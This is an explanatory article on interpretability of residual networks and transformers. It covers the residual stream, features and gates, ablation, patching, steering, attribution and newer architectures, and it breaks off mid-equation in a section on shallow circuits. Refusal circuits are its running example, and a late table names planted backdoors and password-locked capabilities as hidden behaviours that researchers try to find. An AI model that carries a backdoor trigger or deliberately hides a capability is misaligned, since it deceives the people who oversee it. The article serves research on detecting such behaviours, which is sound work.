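# Shallow circuits and additive effects in residual neural networks

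## Layers, features and the question of shallow circuits

In a residual neural network, each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing the input. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all large language models, have this design. What an early layer adds to the vector passed between layers stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a layer near the end of the network can use that early output directly, even with dozens of layers in between.

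Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what computation a trained network carries out. One of its basic questions is how much of a language model's behaviour comes from shallow circuits, which are short chains of computation that can span many layers. In a shallow circuit, one component records a property of the input, and a single later component responds to that record. A model with eighty layers could produce much of its behaviour this way, or it could use its layers to build long chains in which each step depends on the one before. The question is still in dispute, and the answer affects how hard it should be to find a behaviour inside a model, remove it, or predict when it will appear.

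### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each input token. Each token position then has its own running vector, and every layer adds to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the "residual stream" and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers affect one another. The vector has a few hundred numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

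A transformer layer has two parts, or sublayers. The attention sublayer consists of many heads working in parallel, and heads are the only components that move information between token positions. A head assigns a weight to each position up to the current one (its attention pattern), forms a weighted sum of what it extracts from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP sublayer, short for multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately with a large collection of neurons. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the update of layer $l$ in four lines:

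$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$
$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$
$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$
$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the stream as it enters the layer, $a_l$ is what attention adds and $m_l$ is what the MLP adds. Norm is normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position to a standard size. Within each layer, it applies only to the copy that a sublayer takes as input. The stream itself keeps its full length, which tends to grow from layer to layer. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by an output matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

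### Features, and what it means to read or write one

The stream is only useful as a channel if particular pieces of information have recognisable places in it. The usual hypothesis is that they have directions. A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this request is dangerous", and in the simplest case its strength is the dot product of the stream with a fixed vector $v$:

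$$z = v \cdot h_l$$

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, distinguishes features from components. A component is a place where computation happens, such as a head or a neuron. A feature is a variable that the researcher supposes the model uses. Features and components need not correspond one to one, since one neuron can take part in several features and one feature can involve many neurons.

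"Reading" and "writing" are shorthand for two pieces of arithmetic. A component reads a direction when its behaviour depends on the dot product of the stream with that direction, and it writes a direction when it adds a multiple of that direction to the stream. An MLP neuron does both. If $x$ is the normalised stream, the output of a simple MLP is

$$m = \sum_j \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)\, u_j$$

where neuron $j$ reads direction $w_j$, compares the result with a threshold set by $b_j$, and writes direction $u_j$. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear: roughly, it lets positive values through and sets negative ones to zero. A nonlinear unit that works this way, with an output that depends on how strongly some direction is present, is a gate. Many current models use more elaborate MLPs, but the pattern of reading, thresholding and writing carries over. An attention head can act as a gate too, because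 a change in the stream can change where the head attends.

Elhage and colleagues noted that if one component writes direction $u$ and a later one reads direction $w$, the strength of their connection is the product $w \cdot u$, up to the scaling that normalisation introduces. They call such products virtual weights, which exist between any pair of layers, however far apart. *Talking Heads* found examples in two language models, where earlier layers wrote features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them out.

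An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. Models appear to represent more features than the stream has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular, which is called superposition. In the simplest case, three features share a two-dimensional plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. Writing the first feature at strength 1 then gives a reading of −0.5 for each of the other two, and a gate that sets negative values to zero removes this error. If two features are present at once, the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well when few features are active at a time, but a component reading one direction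 usually picks up a little of many others.

### One gate or several

Suppose a user asks a chat model for something harmful. A component in an early layer detects this and adds a "harmful" direction to the residual stream. Twenty layers later, a gate reads that direction and, if the value is high enough, writes a "refuse" direction, which raises the logits of words like "sorry". This is the simplest form of shallow circuit, with one gate between the source feature ("harmful") and the target feature ("refuse").

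Real models contain something close to this. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found separate directions in chat models for whether a request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) measured the same separation by layer in a multilingual model. Harmful and harmless requests were most distinguishable at layer 9. The change in the stream that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer (a cosine of at most 0.10), and its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Some of that growth may only reflect the general growth of the stream with depth, but this wouldn't explain the difference in direction, so something in the model must convert one signal into the other.

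Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the converter in Qwen3-8B, using prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics paired with innocuous ones of the same form. The detection signal forms at layers 15 and 16. A single attention head in layer 17 then attends to the sensitive word, whereas on the paired prompt it attends to punctuation. Heads in layers 22 and 23 strengthen the push toward refusal. Frank calls the layer-17 head a gate in a looser sense than the one above, meaning a component whose state influences whether a later cascade begins. Disabling it only partly weakened five of the six later heads Frank tested. So the real circuit has a trigger, but also later amplifiers and MLPs that carry related signals alongside.

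Refusal also depends on more than a single harm signal. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) copied increasingly large parts of a model's moral representation between the requests in 42 matched pairs, using the open model OLMo-3. The effect on moral judgments kept growing as more was copied, while the effect on refusal levelled off at that of one harm direction. But about three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral representation, so most of the refusal mechanism's input remains unidentified. In a Llama model, refusal drew on moral content more broadly.

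By contrast, some tasks have a middle step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". They found features for Texas inside the model, although the prompt never mentions Texas. When they replaced those features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is a multi-step circuit because one gate has to produce "Texas" before another can use it, but the same study also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating alongside it.

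A model could answer every such question with single gates, one for each combination of city and question. With 1,000 cities and ten facts about each of 50 states, that takes 10,000 gates. If the model finds the state first, it needs 1,000 gates to match cities to states and 500 for the facts about the states. The middle step saves gates when many questions share it. This gives some reason to expect multi-step circuits where facts can be combined in many ways, and shallow ones where a behaviour has a single trigger.

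### Layers spanned, gates and path length

Three quantities are easy to run together when people describe a circuit as "deep". The number of layers it spans is the distance between its first and last component. The number of gates is how many nonlinear steps lie between source feature and target feature. The length of a path is the number of blocks the signal passes through on its way, where a block is one unit that adds its output to the stream, here a single sublayer. Invented examples show how the three come apart:

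| Circuit | Layers spanned | Gates after the source feature | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| An MLP writes "harmful" at layer 10; a gate at layer 30 writes "refuse" | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| The same, with a head at layer 20 copying the mark to the last token | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| An MLP writes "Dallas" at layer 10; gates at layers 11 and 12 write "Texas" and "Austin" | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The copying head in the second row lengthens the path without adding a gate. As long as its attention pattern stays fixed, a head only moves a vector from one position to another and multiplies it by a matrix, which is a linear operation. If the harm mark changed where the head attends, the head would count as a gate.

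The number of gates also depends on where one starts counting, so a claim that a behaviour is shallow should specify where the circuit starts and ends. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia together, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, yet it will advertise either product alone. Refusal might be one gate away from "toxic gas", but it is further from "bleach" and "ammonia" because the model must first work out that the mixture is dangerous. Lindsey and colleagues found several stages even for a plain request for bomb-making instructions. Features for bombs fed features for making a bomb, which fed features for dangerous weapon requests, then harmful requests in general, then refusal.

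"Shallow circuit" has a different meaning in computational complexity theory. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, and that a family of circuits is shallow if its depth stays constant as inputs get longer. A single pass through any transformer with a fixed number of layers is shallow in that sense, the Dallas computation included, so the theorem can't determine how many gates a given behaviour uses.

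### How researchers test for a circuit

Ablation removes part of a model's activity to test whether a behaviour depends on it. The researcher sets a component's output to zero, replaces it with its average over many inputs, or skips a whole layer. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on that component under those conditions, but other behaviours may depend on it too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and removed them one at a time. When the circuits were made of heads and whole MLPs, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy on average by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit with one extraction method, and by 5.4 points more with the other. When the circuits were made of single neurons, the gap was 27 to 29 points, but few of the neurons recurred from one example of a task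 to the next. Ablating a direction can be more selective than ablating a component. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, the refusal rate fell from 0.25 to zero, while the score on moral judgments hardly changed.

Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Frank patched each of ten candidate heads in both directions. Putting the activation from an innocuous prompt into a sensitive one tests whether the head is needed, and the reverse tests whether it is enough. The layer-17 head scored highest on the two tests combined, yet it shifted the measured gap between the prompts by only 1.1% and 0.3%. It also ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads by direct contribution to the output, so a search for the largest contributors would have missed it. *Refusal mechanisms* reports a large effect in Llama-2-7b-chat, where patching a small set of heads was sufficient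 to make the model refuse harmless requests. Patching shows that a site matters, but not how many gates lie between that site and the behaviour.

A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to the stream to change what the model does. The common recipe takes two sets of prompts and subtracts one average activation from the other. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for instance, uses 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts and computes at each layer $l$

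$$\hat{r}_l = \frac{\bar{h}_l^{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_l^{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_l^{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_l^{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

where the bars denote averages. Successful steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, which is weaker than showing that the model ordinarily uses it. Two vectors can also produce the same behaviour for different reasons. Steering along either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes models turn down harmless requests. To tell them apart, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The harm vector changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly"; the refusal vector generally left it at "No". The first result is the more informative one, since "No" is itself a refusal-like word. Nor does the architecture guarantee that steering will work at all. As *How the Residual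 Stream is (Not) Linear* points out, every layer after the added vector responds to it nonlinearly, so the success of steering is an empirical finding. In the multilingual model of *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the effect of a harm vector added at layer 10 died out before the output.

Sparse autoencoders address superposition with a wide extra network that learns to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a candidate feature. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* used a sparse autoencoder at layer 5 of the small model Gemma-2-2b-it to look for features that feed the refusal direction at layer 15. For a harmless question about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, an "infectious disease" feature stood out, and adding it made the model refuse and warn of a dangerous pathogen. The study covered three hand-written prompts,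 and its method does not measure how many gates operate between the two layers. Sparse autoencoders describe what is in the stream at one point but not how the model computed it. Zhao lists other weaknesses, including features that split into several narrower ones and bias in human labels.

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from the same input, using a wide layer in which few features are active at once. Each feature reads one direction and writes another, which makes it a gate in the sense used here, so a researcher can trace and count the steps. But these are the transcoder's steps, and the original MLP may work differently. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a variant whose features can write to the outputs of many MLPs, and got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their method also takes attention patterns as given. In one case,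 the model had begun to answer a disguised request for bomb instructions and broke off at the start of a new sentence. Suppressing the "new sentence" features made the model refuse directly when attention was frozen, but continue complying when attention was free to respond. The mechanism that mattered therefore ran through attention, which the transcoder could not show.

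## Why contributions add in a residual network, and when their effects do not

The residual stream is a running total of component outputs, so a model's output splits exactly into one contribution per component. The effect of removing a component differs from its contribution because later components take its output as input, and their own outputs change when it is removed. A behaviour is mostly a sum of separate contributions when the two quantities are close, while a large gap means that later layers are using the outputs of earlier ones.

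### The final stream as an exact sum

Number a model's blocks (its sublayers) from 1 to $n$. Let $h_0$ be the embedding at some token position and $f_i(h)$ the vector that block $i$ adds when it receives the stream $h$. (The block's own input normalisation sits inside $f_i$, and an attention block also reads the streams at earlier positions.) Then $h_i = h_{i-1} + f_i(h_{i-1})$, and substituting each line into the next gives

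$$h_n = h_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i, \qquad b_i = f_i(h_{i-1})$$

Block contributions add by construction, however nonlinear the blocks are. They can also be divided into smaller contributions that add. Elhage and colleagues split the output matrix of an attention sublayer into one slice per head and show that the sublayer's output is the sum of what its heads write separately. An MLP's output is likewise a sum of contributions from its neurons.

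In its common form, the normalisation before the output matrix divides the final stream by $s$, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. If $w_t$ is the row of the output matrix for token $t$, with those constants absorbed into it, then

$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{w_t \cdot h_n}{s} = \frac{w_t \cdot h_0}{s} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_t \cdot b_i}{s}$$

The value of $s$ depends on the entire final stream, but it is a single number on any one run. If we hold it fixed, the logit is a sum in which component $i$ contributes $w_t \cdot b_i / s$. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution.

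They usually apply it to the difference between two logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the Dallas question, suppose, with invented numbers, that $s$ is 2 and that along the direction "Austin minus Sacramento" the embedding writes 0.4, one head writes 3, one MLP writes 2 and everything else together writes −1.4. The total is 4, and dividing by $s$ gives a logit difference of 2, so the model gives "Austin" about 7.4 times the probability of "Sacramento". The head contributes 1.5 of the difference and the MLP contributes 1.

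A related method, the logit lens, applies the output matrix to the stream after a middle layer, so it reads the sum before later layers have added their terms. Elhage and colleagues credit it to the blogger nostalgebraist. They don't regard the stream as the fundamental object to study, because it is the separate writes making up the stream that connect to the logits.

### Direct and indirect effects

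With two blocks, the output is $h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0))$. Delete the first block and it becomes $h_0 + f_2(h_0)$. The difference between them is

$$\underbrace{f_1(h_0)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0)) - f_2(h_0)}_{\text{indirect}}$$

Direct logit attribution measures only block 1's direct effect on the logits. Block 1 also affects the logits indirectly by changing block 2's output, and this indirect effect can be larger than the direct one or have the opposite sign.

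Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear space in the stream by reading a direction and writing its negative. Suppose an early head adds 5 to a logit and a later neuron of this kind removes four-fifths of that. Attribution then assigns +5 to the head and −4 to the neuron. But removing the head lowers the logit by only 1, because the neuron then has nothing to cancel. The layer-17 head that Frank identified in Qwen3-8B is the reverse case, since its direct contribution is small and most of its effect comes through later heads. Models can also compensate for a missing component in other ways, which widens the gap between the component's attribution and the effect of removing it.

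### From components to paths

To see where indirect effects come from, let the blocks be linear for a moment. Block 1 multiplies the stream by a matrix $A$ and adds the result, and block 2 does the same with $B$. Writing $I$ for the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the two blocks together compute

$$(I + B)(I + A) = I + A + B + BA$$

Each term corresponds to a path on which the signal skips both blocks, passes through only the first, only the second, or both. The component sum for the same network has three terms, $h_0$, $Ah_0$ and $B(I+A)h_0$. The path expansion splits the last into $Bh_0$ and $BAh_0$, according to whether block 2's input came from $h_0$ or from block 1's output.

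Removing block 1 deletes $A$ and $BA$, and removing block 2 deletes $B$ and $BA$. The sum of these effects counts $BA$ twice, so the effects of removing blocks do not add even in a network without gates.

With $n$ linear blocks, the product has $n$ brackets, and each path contains either $I$ or the block's matrix from each bracket. There are therefore $2^n$ paths, of which $\binom{n}{k}$ have length $k$. A transformer with 40 layers has 80 sublayers and so about $10^{24}$ paths.

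Real blocks aren't linear, and then the expansion stops short. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, unrolled three blocks of an image network. In the notation used here, their result is

$$h_3 = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2\big(h_0 + f_1(h_0)\big) + f_3\Big(h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2\big(h_0 + f_1(h_0)\big)\Big)$$

This expression still has $2^3$ routes through it, which Veit and colleagues trace. But the sums inside $f_2$ and $f_3$ generally cannot be split into separate terms, because a nonlinear function of a sum is generally not the sum of the function's values at each term.

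The residual stream at any point is the sum of all earlier component outputs. One can also draw a network as a tree with every path separate, but that does not make the output a sum over those paths. Where two paths overlap, ablating one can change what the other computes. *The residual expansion*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, made an easy mistake when it proposed writing a transformer as a sum of nonlinear paths and treating a circuit as a few terms of that sum. Joseph Miller pointed out in a comment that the blocks don't split this way, and the poster agreed that the maths was wrong.

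### How much of the signal takes long paths

Linear blocks are still useful for asking when long paths matter. Suppose each block multiplies the stream by a small number $e$ and adds the result, so that every path points the same way and nothing cancels. Then $n$ blocks multiply the input by

$$(1 + e)^n = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k} e^k$$

and paths of length $k$ carry a weight of $\binom{n}{k} e^k$ between them. For ten blocks with $e = 0.1$, the total is 2.594:

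| Path length | Number of paths | Combined weight | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 38.6% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.000 | 38.6% |
| 2 | 45 | 0.450 | 17.3% |
| 3 | 120 | 0.120 | 4.6% |
| 4 or more | 848 | 0.024 | 0.9% |

Paths through at most two blocks carry 94% of the output, although 848 of the 1,024 paths pass through at least four. The number of paths of a given length is therefore a very poor indication of how much they contribute.

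It would be wrong to conclude that residual connections make a network shallow. Dividing each weight by the total gives a binomial distribution, in which each block belongs to a path with probability $e/(1+e)$. The mean path length, weighted by contribution, is therefore

$$\frac{ne}{1+e}$$

The mean path length, weighted by contribution to the output, is 0.9 for ten blocks at $e = 0.1$ and 7.3 for 80 blocks of the same strength. In the 80-block network, paths of length two or less carry only 2% of the output. The mean depends roughly on the product $ne$, so it stays below one at any depth if block strength shrinks in proportion to depth, with $e = 1/n$.

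There is some reason to expect weakening. Blocks read a normalised copy of the stream, so their outputs need not grow when the stream does. If they don't, each addition becomes a smaller fraction of the stream as it grows. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the progressive dilution of each layer's contribution. The amount of dilution in a given model has to be measured.

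The result also depends heavily on the assumption that all paths align. If they were all perpendicular instead, their squared lengths would add, a path of length $k$ would count for $e^{2k}$, and the mean path length for 80 blocks would drop from 7.3 to 0.8. Real networks presumably fall between these cases, with some paths cancelling outright. The toy network also has no gates, so its path lengths don't indicate how many gates a circuit uses.

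### The interaction term

A direct way to test whether two effects add is to make both changes together and compare. Let $F(1,1)$ be some measured output, such as a logit, when changes 1 and 2 are both present, $F(1,0)$ the output with only the first, and so on. The interaction term is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, which simplifies to

$$F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0)$$

Suppose two source features feed separate gates that write to the same logit. If one gate adds 2 in response to its source and the other adds 0.5, together they add 2.5. The interaction is zero even if both gates are sharply nonlinear. Additive effects therefore show only that no nonlinear unit receives both changes, not that the model is linear. In practice, superposition makes this separation imperfect.

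Suppose two sources write to the same gate, which computes $\max(0, x - 1)$, and each contributes 0.6 to $x$. Either source alone leaves the output at 0. Together they bring $x$ to 1.2 and the output to 0.2, so the whole effect is interaction, and the gate behaves like a logical AND.

The measured effect of each source depends on the starting run. A researcher who patches one source into a run that has neither will see no effect and may discard both. Removing either source from a run that has both eliminates the full 0.2 effect, so the two losses add up to twice the actual effect. An OR-like unit shows the reverse pattern. If the output is $\min(x, 1)$ and each source writes 1, patching either source into a run with neither produces the full output, while ablating either one from a run with both changes nothing.

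Testing pairs can miss interactions among three or more sources. Suppose three sources each add 0.4 to the input $x$ of the gate $\max(0, x-1)$. Any two add up to 0.8, which leaves the gate's output at zero, so every pairwise interaction measured from the empty run is zero. All three add up to 1.2, and the gate outputs 0.2. Eighty blocks have 3,160 pairs and over 82,000 triples, so nobody is likely to test them all on many inputs.

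Normalisation couples features that share no gate and no direction. Scale the stream $(3, 4, 0)$ to unit length. Its length is 5, so the first coordinate becomes 0.6. Now let another component write 12 along the third axis, perpendicular to everything already there. The length rises to 13 and the first coordinate falls to $3/13$, or 0.23. Nothing has touched the feature in the first coordinate, but a later gate with a threshold of 0.5 that used to respond to it no longer does. (Models typically scale to a root mean square of one instead of a length of one, which changes the numbers by a constant factor.)

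Normalisation divides every coordinate by the same number, so it preserves the ratio of 3 to 4. At the end of the network, a large write in a direction that the output matrix maps to zero therefore makes the model less confident without changing the order of its candidates. In earlier layers, gates have thresholds, so the same write can switch them off.

### Attention, and what freezing it achieves

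An attention head computes a product, and a product creates interactions of its own. Elhage and colleagues write a head's output at position $i$ in a form equivalent to

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \underset{j}{\text{softmax}}\big(x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j\big)$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$. The weights $A_{ij}$ determine where the head looks, and the matrices $W_O W_V$ determine what it carries over from there. Both depend on the stream.

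Suppose an attention head gives one position a weight of 0.2, the value there is 1, and the values elsewhere are zero, so the head outputs 0.2. If one earlier component raises the weight to 0.8, the output rises by 0.6, to 0.8. If another component instead raises the value to 3, the output rises by 0.4, to 0.6. If both act, the output rises by 2.2, to 2.4. This is 1.2 more than the sum of the separate effects, and that interaction is the product of the change in weight (0.6) and the change in value (2).

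An example from small attention-only models is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It relies on a head in the previous layer that marks each position with the identity of the preceding token. The induction head attends to the position whose mark matches the current token, which is the position just after the earlier occurrence. If the text contains "Dursley" split into two tokens and the first of them appears again, the induction head attends to the second and raises its probability. In this role the earlier head contributes nothing directly to the logit, so direct logit attribution assigns the effect to the induction head, even though the induction head could not locate the right position without the earlier head.

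Elhage and colleagues separate this kind of dependence from a simpler one, in which an earlier head changes only the value that a later head carries. For the simpler kind they use a trick called freezing. The researcher runs the model once and records all the attention patterns, then runs it again and forces every head to use the recorded pattern. Each head is now linear. In a model with only attention layers and no normalisation, so is the whole network, and the path expansion that failed for nonlinear blocks becomes exact. For one layer it reads

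$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_O W^h_V W_E\, t_j$$

where $t_j$ is a vector marking which token stands at position $j$, $W_E$ turns it into an embedding and $W_U$ is the output matrix. The first term skips every head, so it can only encode which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each remaining term follows one head from one earlier token.

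The expansion also explains why a single head that makes the model more likely to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also make the errors "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The head's attention pattern depends on both the earlier token and the current one, but which tokens it promotes depends only on the earlier token.

With more layers, two frozen heads in sequence act as one "virtual" head, whose pattern is the product of their patterns. The number of such pairs grows with the square of the depth, but one can measure their combined importance without listing them. Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model with frozen patterns, storing each head's output instead of adding it to the residual stream. They then ran the model repeatedly, each time adding the outputs stored on the previous run and storing the new ones. Each run includes paths through one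 more head than the last, so the change in prediction error between runs measures how much paths of that length contribute.

Paths through two heads mattered little in this model. But the test froze the attention patterns, so it measured only how later heads depend on earlier ones through values. It left out the way the model's induction heads rely on an earlier head for their attention patterns.

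Freezing attention leaves the MLPs nonlinear, because their nonlinearity is in the neurons. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaces the MLPs with transcoder features and freezes both the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators. Each feature's input, before its threshold is applied, is then an exact linear sum over earlier features, so one can identify which earlier features supplied that input on a given prompt.

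A source's share of a gate's input is still not the same as its effect on the gate's output. In the AND case above, linear attribution correctly finds that each source supplied half of the 1.2 that reached the gate, but removing either source reduces the output to zero rather than halving it. Freezing the normalisation also hides the effect of the denominator. With the length held at 13, the feature in the first coordinate contributes 0.23, and the attribution does not show that it would have contributed 0.6 if the other component had been inactive.

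### Architectures that change the sum

Everything so far assumes one stream in which every write has a weight of one. Some large models released in 2026 depart from this in two ways.

Hyper-connections, a design that Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, carry several streams side by side. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the update as

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l)$$

where the rows of $X_l$ are the streams. $A_l$ blends them into a single input for the block, $C_l$ distributes the block's output among them, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. (These are small matrices of mixing weights, unrelated to the $A$ and $B$ of the earlier example.) Substituting each layer into the next, as before, gives

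$$X_L = (B_{L-1} \cdots B_0)\, X_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} (B_{L-1} \cdots B_{i+1})\, C_i\, F_i(A_i X_i)$$

The final state is still exactly a sum with one term per block, but every later layer's mixing matrix acts on what an early block writes. In the usual version, the model also computes $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$ from the current streams, so features can also interact through them. Linear attributions therefore require freezing $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$ along with the attention patterns.

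Unrestricted mixing was unstable. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a 27-billion-parameter model with four streams and found that the product of its mixing matrices could amplify a signal about 3,000 times. They therefore required each $B_l$ to be doubly stochastic, with non-negative entries and every row and column summing to one. This reduced the peak amplification to about 1.6 times. DeepSeek has since used this version in both DeepSeek-V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

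The restriction brings back a good part of the old picture. Let a block write 1 to the first of two streams, and let every later layer keep 90% of each stream in place and swap 10%. After one layer the write stands at 0.9 and 0.1, and after twenty at about 0.51 and 0.49. It has spread evenly, but its total is still 1. Alimaskina, Kazarian and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models*, turn this into a general statement. If $\bar{x}_l$ is the average over streams, then

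$$\bar{x}_{l+1} = \bar{x}_l + v_l\, F_l(A_l X_l)$$

The average is a running sum in which each write is multiplied by a weight $v_l$ that varies from token to token, rather than by 1. Their models average the streams before producing an output, so direct logit attribution carries over with those weights included. In DeepSeek's version the result is only approximate, because twenty rounds of rescaling do not make a matrix exactly doubly stochastic. In *mHC-lite*, Yang and Gao (2026) warn that this error can build up with depth, and they construct the matrices to be exactly doubly stochastic.

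Blocks in the middle of the network read a weighted blend of the streams rather than their average, so the streams can do different jobs. Alimaskina and colleagues found this in models that fill in masked words. Through the middle of the network, one stream preserved the information that early layers had computed about each token, while evidence from the visible words built up at the masked positions. Late layers then read more from that stream and reused the information. The experiments don't establish how many gates lie between the early writing and the late reading.

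How much trained models mix their streams is less clear. In preliminary tests by Xie and colleagues, mixing alone reduced training loss by 0.022, compared with 0.027 for the full design. However, Alimaskina and colleagues cite analyses of trained models whose mixing matrices are close to the identity, and they recovered half of the benefit of a second stream without mixing. *GHC* (2026) calls the variant without mixing identity hyper-connections. In this variant, each stream is an ordinary residual stream, and whatever a block writes to a stream stays there. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) has begun to adapt patching and ablation to models with several streams.

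The other departure gives up the shared running total. In attention residuals, which Chen and colleagues proposed as a remedy for dilution, each sublayer $l$ computes its own weighted average of everything before it:

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i$$

Here $v_0$ is the embedding and every other $v_i$ is the output of an earlier sublayer. Raschka explains in *Attention Residuals* that the weights come from comparing a learned vector for sublayer $l$ with a normalised copy of each $v_i$. A softmax makes the weights sum to one, and they are all equal at the start of training. Because sublayers normalise their input, the network initially behaves like a standard one, and it departs from the plain sum only as training changes the weights.

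The strength of the connection between an early component and a later one that reads its output now includes the factor $\alpha_{i \to l}$, so an early feature can contribute strongly to one layer's input and almost nothing to the next layer's. Because the factor depends on the content of $v_i$, a source feature can also change how much of itself later layers receive. This dependence is nonlinear, so a circuit with one MLP gate may have a second, less obvious gate in its routing. If the factors $\alpha_{i \to l}$ are held fixed, each layer's input is again a linear sum of earlier outputs.

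Attention residuals also change how steering works. A vector added to an ordinary residual stream at layer 10 persists through later layers, but in the full form of attention residuals, a vector added to the input of layer 10 directly affects only that layer, because layer 11 builds its own input from the outputs of earlier layers. To reach later layers directly, the researcher has to add the vector to a layer's output, and each later layer will then weight it differently.

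Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so large models use ordinary addition within groups of consecutive sublayers and compute weights only between groups. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with groups of eight sublayers, so the plain sum holds for four transformer layers at a time. Kimi (2026) reports using attention residuals in Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in inference, with consistent but modest gains. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) combines several streams with learned weights over depth.

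## The proposal that many layers together act like one hidden layer

Once a network's blocks contain gates, its output no longer splits exactly into separate paths, but an approximate description might still work. In December 2024 Andrew Mack, working in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, proposed that a stretch of ten or more transformer layers behaves for many purposes like a single hidden layer of gates. If so, researchers could list the gates in the stretch and see which features trigger which behaviours, without following the computation through every layer.

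### Persistent shallow circuits

Mack calls this idea the principle that persistent shallow circuits are important. It holds that simple, shallow circuits activate many of the high-level features researchers care about, and that the effects of important features persist across layers while the effects of less important ones fade. A network with one hidden layer should therefore approximate a deep slice of the model (everything between a source layer $s$ and a target layer $t$).

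The claim about persistence starts from the observation that a random vector added to the residual stream usually has less effect on later layers as depth increases. Mack reasons that a network computes a vast number of intermediate features between any two neighbouring layers, and that later computation may never use most of them. Comparing neighbouring layers would pick up all of these features, whereas comparing distant layers should pick up mainly the ones that later computation uses.

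In Mack's picture, the source feature is a "semantic summary" of the input and the target feature is a "high-level action". The examples come from work on finding hidden behaviours in models:

| Behaviour | Hypothesised source feature | Hypothesised target feature |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmful request | The user requests harmful information | Refuse the request |
| A planted backdoor | The trigger is present | Produce the backdoored behaviour |
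| A password-locked capability | The password is absent | Suppress the capability |

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A password-locked model performs badly at some task unless the prompt contains a password. Mack offered these pairs as hypotheses and did not trace the circuits behind them.

### The equation

Add a vector of length $R$ to the stream at layer $s$, pointing along the unit vector $\theta$. Then measure how much the stream at layer $t$ changes, averaged over token positions and a set of prompts, and call this change $\Delta(\theta)$. The proposal is that

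$$\Delta(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} f_k(v_k \cdot \theta)\, u_k + \epsilon(\theta)$$

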